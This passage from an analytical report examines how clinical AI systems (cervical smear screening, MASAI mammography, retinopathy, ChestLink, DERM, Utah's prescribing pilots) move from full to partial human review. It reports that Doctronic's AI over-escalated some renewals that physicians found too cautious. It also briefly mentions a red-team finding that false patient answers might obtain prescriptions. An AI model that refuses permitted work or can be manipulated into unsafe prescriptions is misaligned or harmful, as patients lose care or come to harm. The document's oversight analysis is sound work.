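| Transpara, in the MASAI trial | Mammograms | The second of two readings, for most scans | A cancer diagnosed between screening rounds |
| LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR | Photographs of the retina | The specialist's reading, for all gradable images | The next yearly eye test |
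| ChestLink | Chest X-rays | The radiologist's reading, for X-rays it calls normal | A later scan or illness |
| DERM | Photographs of skin lesions | The dermatologist's reading, for lesions it calls benign | The patient's return to a doctor |

### Smears that nobody read

*The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* reports that the FDA first approved AutoPap for rescreening smears that people had already read, and in 1998 approved it for primary screening, in which the machine scans slides before anyone reads them. The machine ranked each slide by how likely it was to be abnormal. The laboratory could file the lowest-ranked slides, up to 25% of those scanned successfully, without anyone looking at them. Cytotechnologists read the rest, and the machine selected at least 15% of slides for a second human reading.

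For 1,000 smears, that comes to 750 first readings and 150 second readings, or 900 in all. Under the 10% rule for negative smears, the laboratory would have needed nearly 1,100. The saving was about 18%, less than the headline figure of 25%.

The evidence for AutoPap came from a trial before its approval. Wilbur and colleagues (1998) put about 25,000 smears through both routine and AutoPap-assisted practice, and the assisted practice found at least as many of the abnormal smears. Once the system was in use, however, second readings concentrated on slides it ranked as suspicious, so they could not show how often it wrongly classified a slide as normal.

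AutoPap could not rank every slide. In *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors*, a study of 9,665 specimens from 2000 and 2001, it could not process 977 (10.1%). Twelve of those were abnormal, including one with a high-grade abnormality. A laboratory using AutoPap therefore still needed people to read about one slide in ten, however much it trusted the machine's results on the rest.

*Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* distinguishes machines that screen without a cytotechnologist from interactive systems, in which the machine and the cytotechnologist depend on each other. AutoPap's successor moved towards the second kind. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cancer Screening and Diagnosis*, the FocalPoint GS system of 2008 picks out the ten areas of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells. The human reads less of each slide but still makes the diagnosis. *Cervicovaginal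 cytology in patients undergoing pelvic radiotherapy using the Focalpoint system* describes the system's use at a Brazilian cancer hospital, where cytotechnologists read 9,345 samples manually, then reread them with the system's guidance a year later without knowing their first results.

### MASAI: one radiologist or two

Sweden's breast screening programme normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could identify the scans that need two readers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

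The software, Transpara, gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read scans with a low or intermediate score and two read those with a high score. The trial both removed a reader from most scans and gave the radiologists decision support from the software.

A high score was 10, which the software is designed to give to about a tenth of scans. Of 1,000 scans, about 900 would therefore be read once and 100 twice, for a total of 1,100 readings instead of 2,000. This 45% reduction is close to the 44% that *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives for the trial.

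The researchers' first safety analysis covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that AI-supported screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and double reading found 5.1, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In the full trial, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 with double reading.

Finding more cancers at screening does not prove that fewer were missed. To test whether fewer were missed, the researchers counted interval cancers, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines as breast cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed between two rounds or within two years of the last scheduled round. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for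 interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

Those rates amount to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from roughly 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening could have cut interval cancers by about a third or raised them by 18%. The trial met its test of non-inferiority but did not establish a reduction.

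The same counts give a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI (6.4 of every 7.95 cancers were found at screening and the other 1.55 afterwards) and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a larger gain in sensitivity, from 60% to 71.1%, for women with extremely dense breasts, in whom tumours are harder to see.

AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the interval cancer rate fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, or about one fewer interval cancer for every seven extra cancers found. Some of the other six would probably have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives a more hopeful interpretation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Results from the next screening round would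 help settle how much the extra detection helps.

In an earlier study, *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran the software on the previous mammograms of 429 Swedish women who later had an interval cancer. According to the summary in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, 143 of the scans scored 10. In 83 of these, the software marked the right place and radiologists could see at least minimal signs of cancer, which gives a possible 19.3% reduction in interval cancers. The other 286 scans scored 9 or less, so under MASAI's rule only one radiologist would have read them.

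A radiologist read every scan in MASAI, including those with the lowest score. The trial is strong evidence that a programme with two readers can usually replace one of them with AI. It provides no direct evidence about having no reader, which is what would happen if a clinic where one physician checks each output dropped that check.

### Eyes and chest X-rays

The best-known system that works without a human reader screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. The FDA authorised it in 2018 under the name IDx-DR.

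Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) had tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. A specialist reading centre determined the correct diagnoses from more detailed images, and the researchers set minimum thresholds in advance of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The software achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, and it could grade 96.1% of patients.

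About 24% of the patients had disease that called for a referral. At those rates, roughly one in 25 of the software's negative results is wrong, compared with one in 87 of the renewal system's approvals. Each of these errors usually does less harm, because retinopathy tends to progress slowly and the patient should be tested again within a year. Many people with diabetes also miss their eye tests, so without the software they may get no reading at all.

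ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes reports for chest X-rays in which it finds no abnormality and leaves the rest to radiologists. It received a European CE mark for autonomous use in 2022. Oxipit described a gradual introduction at each hospital, in which the software first runs on old X-rays, then radiologists check its reports, and finally the reports go out without a check.

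Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' original reports. But it called only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays normal. ChestLink would therefore have issued unreviewed reports for 130 patients, sparing radiologists less than 9% of their readings. Ten of those reports, or one in 13, would have missed an abnormality, and one of the missed abnormalities was critical. So many were wrong despite the high sensitivity because most of these hospital patients had abnormal X-rays.

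In a healthier population, a smaller share of the "normal" reports would be wrong, even at the same sensitivity, and more X-rays would qualify for an automatic report.

### DERM under a second read

DERM, made by Skin Analytics in London, is the best-documented example of a system moving from full review to none. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) uses it for people whose general practitioner has referred them urgently for suspected skin cancer. Staff photograph the lesion through a dermoscope, a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone. If DERM labels every lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway with advice on what to watch for. Otherwise, a dermatologist reviews the case.

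The software leans towards caution. It reports the most dangerous diagnosis whose threshold the lesion crosses, even if a harmless one is more likely.

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes the use of Skin Analytics' DERM software at trusts (NHS hospital organisations) in Birmingham and West Suffolk between July 2021 and October 2022. Within 48 hours, a dermatologist working with the company reviewed every case that DERM marked for discharge. If she disagreed, the patient went to a hospital dermatologist. The company replaced version A of the software with version B in April 2022, so the two can be compared.

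| Both trusts together | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases marked for discharge | 1,561 | 1,783 |
| Discharges overturned by the second reader | 583 (37%) | 734 (41%) |
| Cancers found among the overturned cases | 12 | 0 |

The biopsies and later diagnoses suggest that version B was better than version A, although second readers overturned its discharges slightly more often. Second readers found about one cancer per 130 reads with version A. With version B, they found none in 1,783 reads and sent 734 people back to hospital dermatologists. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) prices the company's second read at £17, so the 1,783 reads would cost about £30,000.

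By the zero-error shortcut, finding no cancers in 1,783 cases is compatible with a cancer rate of up to about one in 600. That assumes the second reader overturned every discharge of a patient with cancer, and some final diagnoses were still outstanding. Patients whose discharge the second reader accepted had no biopsy. Thomas and colleagues report that none had yet returned with cancer, but a patient with a slow-growing cancer might not return until after the study ended. Several of the authors worked for the company.

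The update to version B raised the share of benign lesions recognised from 41–49% to 70–73%. But sensitivity for all lesions that should stay on the pathway, including precancerous ones, fell from 93.4% to 87.4% in Birmingham and from 94.9% to 89.5% in West Suffolk. Sensitivity for cancer did not fall. Whether version B was better therefore depends on how harmful it is to delay diagnosis of a precancerous lesion.

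### Letting DERM discharge patients alone

NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the NHS on which technologies to use. Its committee first recommended only more research on DERM. After appeals, a panel decided that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments, and that the framework would have led to a positive recommendation. In May 2025, NICE allowed the NHS to use DERM for three years, autonomously or with a second read, on these conditions:

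- The company must arrange to collect further evidence, confirm its progress every year and submit the results at the end. NICE may withdraw the guidance if it does not.
- A healthcare professional must review cases involving black or brown skin.
- Services must monitor DERM's accuracy regularly and add safeguards where necessary, such as a professional review.

The condition about skin colour reflects how little evidence there was on darker skin. In the Birmingham and West Suffolk data, only 94 lesions on the two darkest of six skin types had a final diagnosis, and one of them was an invasive cancer. DERM referred it correctly, but one case is very little evidence of its sensitivity. The condition also depends on staff recording skin type. Under version A, Birmingham had no record of it for 63% of lesions.

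NICE also cites an estimate that a second read could raise sensitivity for cancer from 95% to about 98%. In a trust that receives 10,000 urgent referrals a year, DERM would assess roughly 450 people with cancer, because about a quarter of lesions are unsuitable for DERM and about 6% of referrals turn out to be cancer. The second read would find about 14 cancers that DERM alone would miss.

Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that dropping the second read would save such a trust about £60,000 and 900 dermatologist appointments, so each extra cancer the second read finds costs about £4,400 and takes 67 appointments. That seems worthwhile for a melanoma, which can kill, but harder to justify for a basal cell carcinoma, which seldom spreads, when other patients are waiting for the same dermatologists. If version B's record of no missed cancers held up, the second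 read would be worth much less.

NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* suggests that a new site consider starting with a second read and move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". It sets no minimum number of cases or maximum number of errors for making that move. Skin Analytics explains that the second-read period helps staff learn to take good photographs and apply the exclusion rules. In its view, DERM's performance is not in question, and individual trusts do not have to generate the evidence that NICE wants.

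It makes sense to treat photography as a local matter and the software's accuracy as a national one, but bad photographs could cause missed cancers. A trust could test for this by having second readers check the patients DERM marks for discharge. To rule out a rate of one missed cancer in 200 discharges, it would need about 600 second reads that found no missed cancers, which would take about ten weeks if DERM marked 3,000 patients a year for discharge. The second readers could miss some cancers too, but even an imperfect number would be clearer than "local confidence".

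Autonomous use has since spread. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust introduced DERM at one London hospital in 2022 and later extended it to another (*West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology*). Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that autonomous DERM would start that autumn in all 18 trusts in the South East of England, which serve 9 million people (*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*). Twenty-five trusts already used DERM.

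Stanciuc reports that, in the company's monitoring data, DERM had a sensitivity of about 98% and correctly ruled out skin cancer 99.5% of the time. If the second figure refers to the patients it clears, one in 200 of them has skin cancer. The company expects to free about 27,000 appointments a year in the region. If each represents one discharged patient, about 135 people with skin cancer would be discharged every year. Dermatologists also miss cancers. In a comparison written for an NHS England programme, they were right in 98.9% of cases when they ruled out melanoma face to face, compared with 99.8% for DERM.

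The first results from autonomous use are encouraging but incomplete. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) summarises a study of 8,391 patients at two hospital sites, where 86% of patients agreed to a decision by AI alone. After exclusions, DERM discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other. The researchers estimated that this saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time compared with face-to-face appointments. The summary calls false negatives "rare" without giving a number, and says no patient came to harm within the available follow-up. Without a second read, though, most missed cancers would be discovered only when patients came back.

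### A trial first, or a calibration period

One route to less human review is a trial with a set standard before routine use, which MASAI and the retinopathy system followed. DERM and ChestLink relied more on the second route, a calibration period.

A randomised trial can compare the new arrangement with the old one. If interval cancers had risen in both MASAI groups because of a change in the population, the comparison would still have been fair. DERM's second read had no such comparison group, so NICE still wants to know how DERM with teledermatology (remote assessment from photographs) compares with teledermatology alone. Researchers also set a trial's number of patients and main outcome before it starts, and a well-written gate would also specify these in advance.

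But trials are slow. The first women entered MASAI in April 2021, and the interval cancer results came out in January 2026. DERM went from version A to version B in nine months. A vendor that updates its product every year could be several versions ahead by the time a trial like MASAI has results.

Trials also take place in particular hospitals with particular staff, so a calibration period at a new site can reveal differences that a trial elsewhere would not, such as blurred photographs or more elderly patients. Calibration is much less useful for detecting rare harms. A screening centre that reads 10,000 mammograms a year would expect about 16 interval cancers at MASAI's rate. If it had 20 the next year, it could not tell whether screening had become worse, because chance alone would produce 20 or more in about one year in six.

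The two routes are best used together. A trial, or pooled data from many hospitals, should establish how often the system misses serious disease. Each hospital can then use a shorter period of full review to check that its own images and patients resemble those in the evidence, with a numerical limit if its caseload is large enough. DERM's introduction roughly followed this pattern, but without a randomised trial at the start or a numerical limit at the end.

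### Biopsies, later scans and steady inputs

Imaging readings can often be checked against what is later found in the patient, an advantage that most clinical tasks lack. A biopsy can show whether a lesion was cancer, and a cancer registry can reveal cancers missed on a mammogram. These checks can expose errors even when the human reader and the software both made them.

Even in imaging, diagnoses are confirmed unevenly, because doctors biopsy lesions that somebody suspects but rarely those that everyone calls benign. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) describes a study of a related product, DERM+, that included only lesions already chosen for biopsy. DERM+ detected 93.7% of melanomas but recognised only 24.4% of the harmless lesions, a far smaller share than version B recognised in ordinary use. Doctors biopsy the harmless lesions that look dangerous, so a figure from biopsies alone can differ greatly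 from a figure for all patients.

The inputs also vary less than in most clinical work, partly because the systems exclude images they cannot handle. DERM excludes lesions under nails or hidden by hair, for example, and a human has to handle every excluded case. Changing the camera ends this consistency. In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero, which assesses lesions from an ordinary smartphone photograph taken without a dermoscope. Years of results from dermoscope images can't establish how well DERM Zero reads these photographs, particularly if patients or pharmacy staff take them.

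Imaging is an even weaker comparison for prescription renewals. No test comparable to a biopsy can show that a renewal was wrong, and a patient's dizziness may come from the wrong dose, a virus or too little sleep. A mammogram contains most of what the radiologist has to judge, but the photograph of the lisinopril bottle lacked the fact that mattered, which was in the patient's cardiologist's note. If screening misses a slow disease, the next round may find it, but a wrong dose can start to do harm with the first tablet.

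## Utah's staged prescribing pilots

Utah is trying staged review on real prescriptions. If the agency that licenses the profession agrees, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular state rules for one company, for up to 12 months at a time, while the company tests its product and reports the results. Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI have agreements for prescription renewals, Nolla Health has one for acne treatment, and Expect Fitness has one for physical therapy. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that state and federal law technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

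### Doctronic's three phases

Doctronic's agreement came first. The text that the Utah Department of Commerce posted has the heading "draft", but it carries signatures dated 23 and 24 October 2025. It divides review into three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews every renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
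3. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The company also analyses escalated cases every quarter and reviews outcomes once a year.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* mistakenly describes the second phase as a 10% sample. Under the agreement, sampling starts only in the third phase.

The first gate has changed since the parties signed. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions within that group. "250 per drug class" therefore misdescribes the 2025 text but is close to the current rule.

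The new rule also counts prescriptions, whereas the signed text counted patients, so a patient who renews three drugs now counts three times. If the AI misses that she has kidney disease, all three renewals may be wrong for the same reason, which makes them weaker evidence than renewals for three different people. Multiple renewals per patient are probably common. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription.

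The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase but sets no pass mark for any of the measures. In the first phase, they are the share of requests that the AI approves, the physicians' agreement rate, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy. The second phase adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and the third adds patient satisfaction and speed. The office says that a tool ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before review becomes lighter. Doctronic instead needs officials' approval to leave the first phase, so the decision depends on whether they think the results are good enough.

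There is also no deadline for the retrospective reviews in the second phase, although the state later told its medical board that they would happen soon after the prescription is issued. A physician who reviewed a 30-day renewal a month later could not prevent any harm from those 30 days of medication.

### When a case goes to a physician

A patient first proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system then queries Surescripts, a network that supplies pharmacy dispensing records. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, it must send the case to a physician. This check would probably have caught the renewal for the man whose cardiologist had halved his lisinopril. It would not have helped if the cardiologist had told him to cut his tablets in half, because there would have been no new prescription.

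The system must also escalate a case that falls outside clinical guidelines, contains conflicting information, exceeds a set level of complexity, or suggests that the drug is causing a problem. The agreement does not specify that level. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and send it back to a Doctronic physician.

If the system cannot identify the patient or read the prescription, it displays a message that it cannot help and gives her an email address for technical support, rather than referring her to a physician. A patient with a smudged label and two tablets left may need a clinician more than technical support. A review of AI decisions could easily miss these cases, because the AI never reaches a decision about the drug.

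### A list of 192 drugs

The original drug list has 192 entries in nine classes. Many, such as vitamins and antihistamines, are fairly harmless. The riskier ones include the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding, and the antiarrhythmic flecainide. In the earlier three-drug example, an antiarrhythmic needed review at almost any error rate.

Under the original gate, 250 patients with one renewal each would have averaged 1.3 cases per drug. If every drug were equally popular, about 50 of the 192 drugs would not have appeared. Even a drug that made up a tenth of all renewals would have appeared only 25 times, and 25 error-free renewals are compatible with an error rate of up to 11%. The gate could therefore provide some evidence about how the system handles common renewals in general, but almost none about any particular drug.

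The amended gate is better because vitamin renewals no longer count toward ending full review of anticoagulants. Drugs within a group still share one total. If the groups match the nine classes on the list, the cardiovascular group contains about 40 drugs, so 250 renewals would average about six per drug. The group for preventing blood clots contains only five drugs, but one is aspirin, and 250 renewals that were mostly aspirin would reveal little about rivaroxaban.

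The state has also removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets. In May 2026, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed extra safeguards for several of the drugs that remained:

- For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the system would ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days, the patient would see a physician at about day 90, and current laboratory results would have to be on file.
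- For steroids, the system could not renew short courses in which the dose tapers off. Patients on long-term prednisone would see a physician at day 60 and every three months afterwards.
- For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, the patient would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

The memorandum does not include ticagrelor, which is in the same class as clopidogrel and can also cause bleeding.

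The memorandum's main subject is whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's full medical record. A dispensing record shows which drugs a patient has collected. A full record may also contain her kidney function, a new diagnosis, or a specialist's note about changing the dose. The office accepts that this information matters most in the treatment of long-term conditions, which is what the pilot covers. It still decided against making the full record compulsory, for three main reasons:

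- About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude many of them.
- Other renewals often rely on limited information too. A Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file, and physicians covering for colleagues may approve requests from a queue without much individual review.
- The drug list already leaves out the drugs for which a full record would matter most.

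Instead, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth visit, and that it record why they decline.

The first two reasons are good, but the third is doubtful. The memorandum describes the list as excluding drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes metformin and statins, which the memorandum gives as examples of drugs for which recent laboratory results are relevant. It also includes levothyroxine, whose dose depends on a blood test.

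### The first five months of results

When the state announced the pilot in January 2026, Deseret News (2026) repeated Doctronic's 99% figure for agreement on treatment plans, which came from the company's urgent-care study. The state published the first results for renewals in a May data sheet, which Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarise. The last column of the table scales the percentages to 1,000 requests.

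| Result | Reported share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 91% of recommendations | 655 |
| First or second physician agreed | 97% of recommendations | 698 |
| AI escalated the request | 28% of requests | 280 |
| Physician agreed with the escalation | 69% of escalations | 193 |
| Physician found it too cautious | 31% of escalations | 87 |

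Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and neither article gives the number of cases. The 95% interval for the 91% agreement rate would run from about 86% to 94% with 250 requests, and from 78% to 97% with 50.

The 97% figure is an example of discrepant resolution. When the first physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, a second physician reviewed the case and approved the renewal about two-thirds of the time. Neither article mentions a second physician checking the 91% that the first had approved. The 97% is therefore the share that at least one physician approved, and the share that both would approve cannot be higher than 91%.

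The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board describe the results more favourably, stating that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That comparison would be useful, but the slides give no figures. Second opinions sought only when a reviewer disagreed with the AI could not support it.

A more basic problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI missed a patient's kidney disease, the physician reading its summary might miss it too and agree to a wrong renewal. An independent reviewer with access to the full medical record could find some of these errors by checking a random sample of the approved cases.

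The results allow a rough estimate of what full review was achieving. Both physicians wanted more information in about 3% of the AI's recommendations. In the second phase, those renewals would go to the pharmacy before any physician saw them. Reviewing every renewal to stop that 3% is worthwhile if each one stopped would otherwise do, on average, more harm than the equivalent of 33 reviews, or about 100 minutes of a physician's time. The average could well be lower than that for a hay-fever drug, since an overdue blood test usually does no harm, but it is probably much higher for an anticoagulant. Full review may therefore be worthwhile for some drugs on the list and not for others, which is another argument for letting each group advance separately.

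The state seems untroubled by the escalations that physicians found too cautious. In the data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, the office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. That might spare patients a wait, but the system would then approve cases it used to escalate, and the 250 prescriptions already counted would include few like them. The company should have physicians review the newly approved cases before release, even in a group that has already passed its gate.

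### Who checked the results

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Their employer benefits if they agree with its product, and they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding. They may have been fair, but the state needs someone else to confirm the figures. The state has started an independent evaluation, according to Fierce Healthcare and the slides, but neither source gives any results.

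The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an earlier update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, when the system had been live for about three months. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases where physicians disagreed with the AI, and none was worse than "minor-to-moderate". This is mildly reassuring, but the ratings cover only problems that its physicians noticed.

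The update also mentions a red-team report, for which outside testers tried to make the system fail. They found potential vulnerabilities under "adversarial usage". The office concluded that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely, and that hard stops prevent the system from supplying controlled drugs. The update doesn't describe the vulnerabilities, so it is hard to judge how reassuring this is. A patient who has run out of tablets has an obvious reason to say that her blood test is up to date and that she has no side effects, even if neither is true. If the testers got prescriptions by giving false answers like these, ordinary patients could do the same without seeing it as an attack.

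The pilot was still in its first phase in October 2026. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that a physician had to approve every recommended renewal. The first 12-month term ended that month, and the office says continuing the pilot requires a new decision. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, but according to the office's FAQ, the state may grant two.

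### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing physicians, called for the immediate suspension of the pilot in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day.

| The board's concern | The state's reply |
|---|---|
| The board learned of the pilot only after it was live. | Several medical professionals reviewed it before launch. The state wants to involve the board more in future. |
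| Every refill requires clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. | The AI must assess these points, and a physician reviews every renewal in the first phase. |
| Patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. | A physician must see them at regular intervals, in person or by telehealth. |
| Financial motives must not override patient safety. | The state has no interest in any company's financial results. |
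| The state should suspend the pilot. | Physicians review every decision, so the pilot already operates at the standard of care. |

The state also objected to how the board had acted, because Utah law requires public bodies to agree on such letters in open meetings.

The state's reason for refusing a suspension is fairly strong for the first phase. A physician who reads every renewal before release can stop a bad one, although evidence on automation bias suggests she will miss some. But the pilot is meant to move beyond that phase, and the state's reply gives no figure for the "consistent safety" that Doctronic must demonstrate first. The American College of Physicians made this objection in its own letter to the board, arguing that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently.

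On finances, the reply covers the state but not Doctronic, which does have an interest in the outcome. It also doesn't dispute that the board heard about the pilot late.

The board's case also has a weakness, because in its letter it compares the AI with a physician who reassesses the patient at every refill. If the office is right about physicians who approve requests from a queue, many patients do not get such a reassessment now. A fair test would compare the AI with ordinary renewals, including those that arrive late or not at all.

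The changes to its drug list and first gate made the pilot more cautious after the dispute. The board set up a working group that now comments on new proposals.

### The other four pilots

Legion Health's agreement covers only maintenance drugs for mental health, such as common antidepressants. It excludes controlled drugs, benzodiazepines and antipsychotics. A summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists hard stops, findings that require the system to hand over to a clinician. These include suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects and pregnancy.

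The other three pilots date from October 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight describes how each works in *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Unlike the renewal systems, Nolla Health's app can start a treatment. It scores the severity of a patient's acne from photographs of the face at five angles, then chooses a cream or gel from a short list. It cannot prescribe tablets, and it must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told KPCW that acne is common and comparatively low-risk (*Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

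August AI renews existing prescriptions for adults in a stable condition. Like Doctronic, it checks Surescripts, and it also screens for suicidal thoughts and gaps in treatment. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI has about 148 drugs on its list and will start with the lower-risk ones.

Expect Fitness's system assigns a diagnosis from a pelvic health questionnaire and drafts an exercise plan rather than a drug prescription. A physical therapist reviews the plan in the first phase. The system is meant to let a small number of therapists treat more patients remotely.

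| Pilot | Review before release | Full review afterwards | Later sampling | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | State approval, with no pass mark for agreement |
| Legion Health | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly, at random | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
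| Nolla Health | Every prescription, by two physicians | Every prescription, weekly | At least 10% a month | At least 95% agreement, no missed hard stops and state approval |
| August AI | Every renewal at first | In later phases | – | Performance benchmarks and state approval |
| Expect Fitness | Every plan at first | – | – | Performance benchmarks and state approval |

The public descriptions of August AI and Expect Fitness give no numbers for their gates. Companies must notify the state before they begin, so the October announcement does not mean any of the three new systems had started treating patients.

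### What the gates would establish

Whether Doctronic's results would pass depends on which gate is applied and how agreement is counted. Its 91% agreement rate would fail both Legion's gate and Nolla's. The 97% figure, which includes second opinions, would pass Nolla's but still fail Legion's. A pass means little if a company may choose how to count agreement after seeing the results.

Legion has the strictest limits. To pass the first gate, it can have at most four disagreements in 250 requests, and four are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%. The second gate allows at most nine in 1,000, and nine are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%. A system that passed both would almost certainly agree with its reviewers most of the time.

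However, none of the published gates requires a company to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, and a physician who approved everything without reading it would give Legion a score of 100%. A threshold as high as 99% may make this worse, because each reviewer request for another blood test brings the company closer to failing. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* correctly describes the audit structure as clearer than Doctronic's, but the state still needs to know how carefully the reviewers worked.

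Legion's percentages also weight every disagreement equally, so renewing an antidepressant for a patient who had described suicidal thoughts would count as one disagreement in 250. Nolla's agreement limits serious errors separately by requiring no missed hard stops.

How informative that requirement is depends on how many patients should have triggered a hard stop. According to the state's FAQ, Nolla must meet its standard "across hundreds of cases". Suppose it treats 300 people and 15 of them are pregnant or have another reason for exclusion. Even if the app stops all 15, it could still miss up to 18% of such patients in the long run. Nolla could get a better estimate by testing the app on several hundred invented patients who should be excluded, though these would not include real people who don't yet know they are pregnant.

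Nolla's 95% agreement rate may be reasonable for acne creams, though it is less strict than Legion's 99%. If 5% of prescriptions were wrong, each wrong one did 20 units of harm by irritating the skin or failing to work, and a physician caught 60% of them, a review would prevent an average of 0.6 units of harm, less than the 1 unit the review takes. The serious risks come from patients who should not receive the drug at all, and the hard stops are meant to address those risks.

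Nolla's other strength is that two physicians independently review every prescription in the first phase. The state could compare their findings to estimate what share of errors each physician catches. The state also needs a rule for cases where only one physician disagrees with the AI. If each disagrees in 4% of cases, and never in the same cases, the agreement rate is 96% by either physician's count but only 92% if both must agree with the AI.

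August AI's plan to start with lower-risk drugs makes early mistakes less harmful, but good results with those drugs would be weak evidence about the riskier ones that follow. The plan would therefore need a separate gate for each level of risk. Expect Fitness's agreement rate could hide wrong diagnoses. A questionnaire cannot replace an examination, so the diagnosis may be wrong even when a therapist agrees that the exercise plan fits it. It would be more useful to measure how often a therapist who examines the patient reaches the same diagnosis.

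Once sampling begins, these pilots will find few individual errors. If Doctronic reviews 5% of renewals and its physicians catch 60% of the errors they see, about 33 wrong renewals will occur on average before a reviewer finds one. Nolla's 10% sample would halve that number. The state therefore relies heavily on reports from patients and pharmacists. For the acne and physical therapy pilots, companies must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours, and the system then goes back to full human review. The state's FAQ gives no similar rule for a slow decline, such as an agreement rate that falls from 97% to 90% over six months. Doctronic's agreement has no automatic return to full review, although the state can change or end the pilot at any time.

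## Who may reduce review, and who answers for errors

Utah can suspend its own rules for a company, but not federal law. Neither state nor federal law sets a general rule on how many AI outputs a human must check. Clinics that want to review less therefore have to work out their legal position from laws about medical devices, professional licences and negligence.

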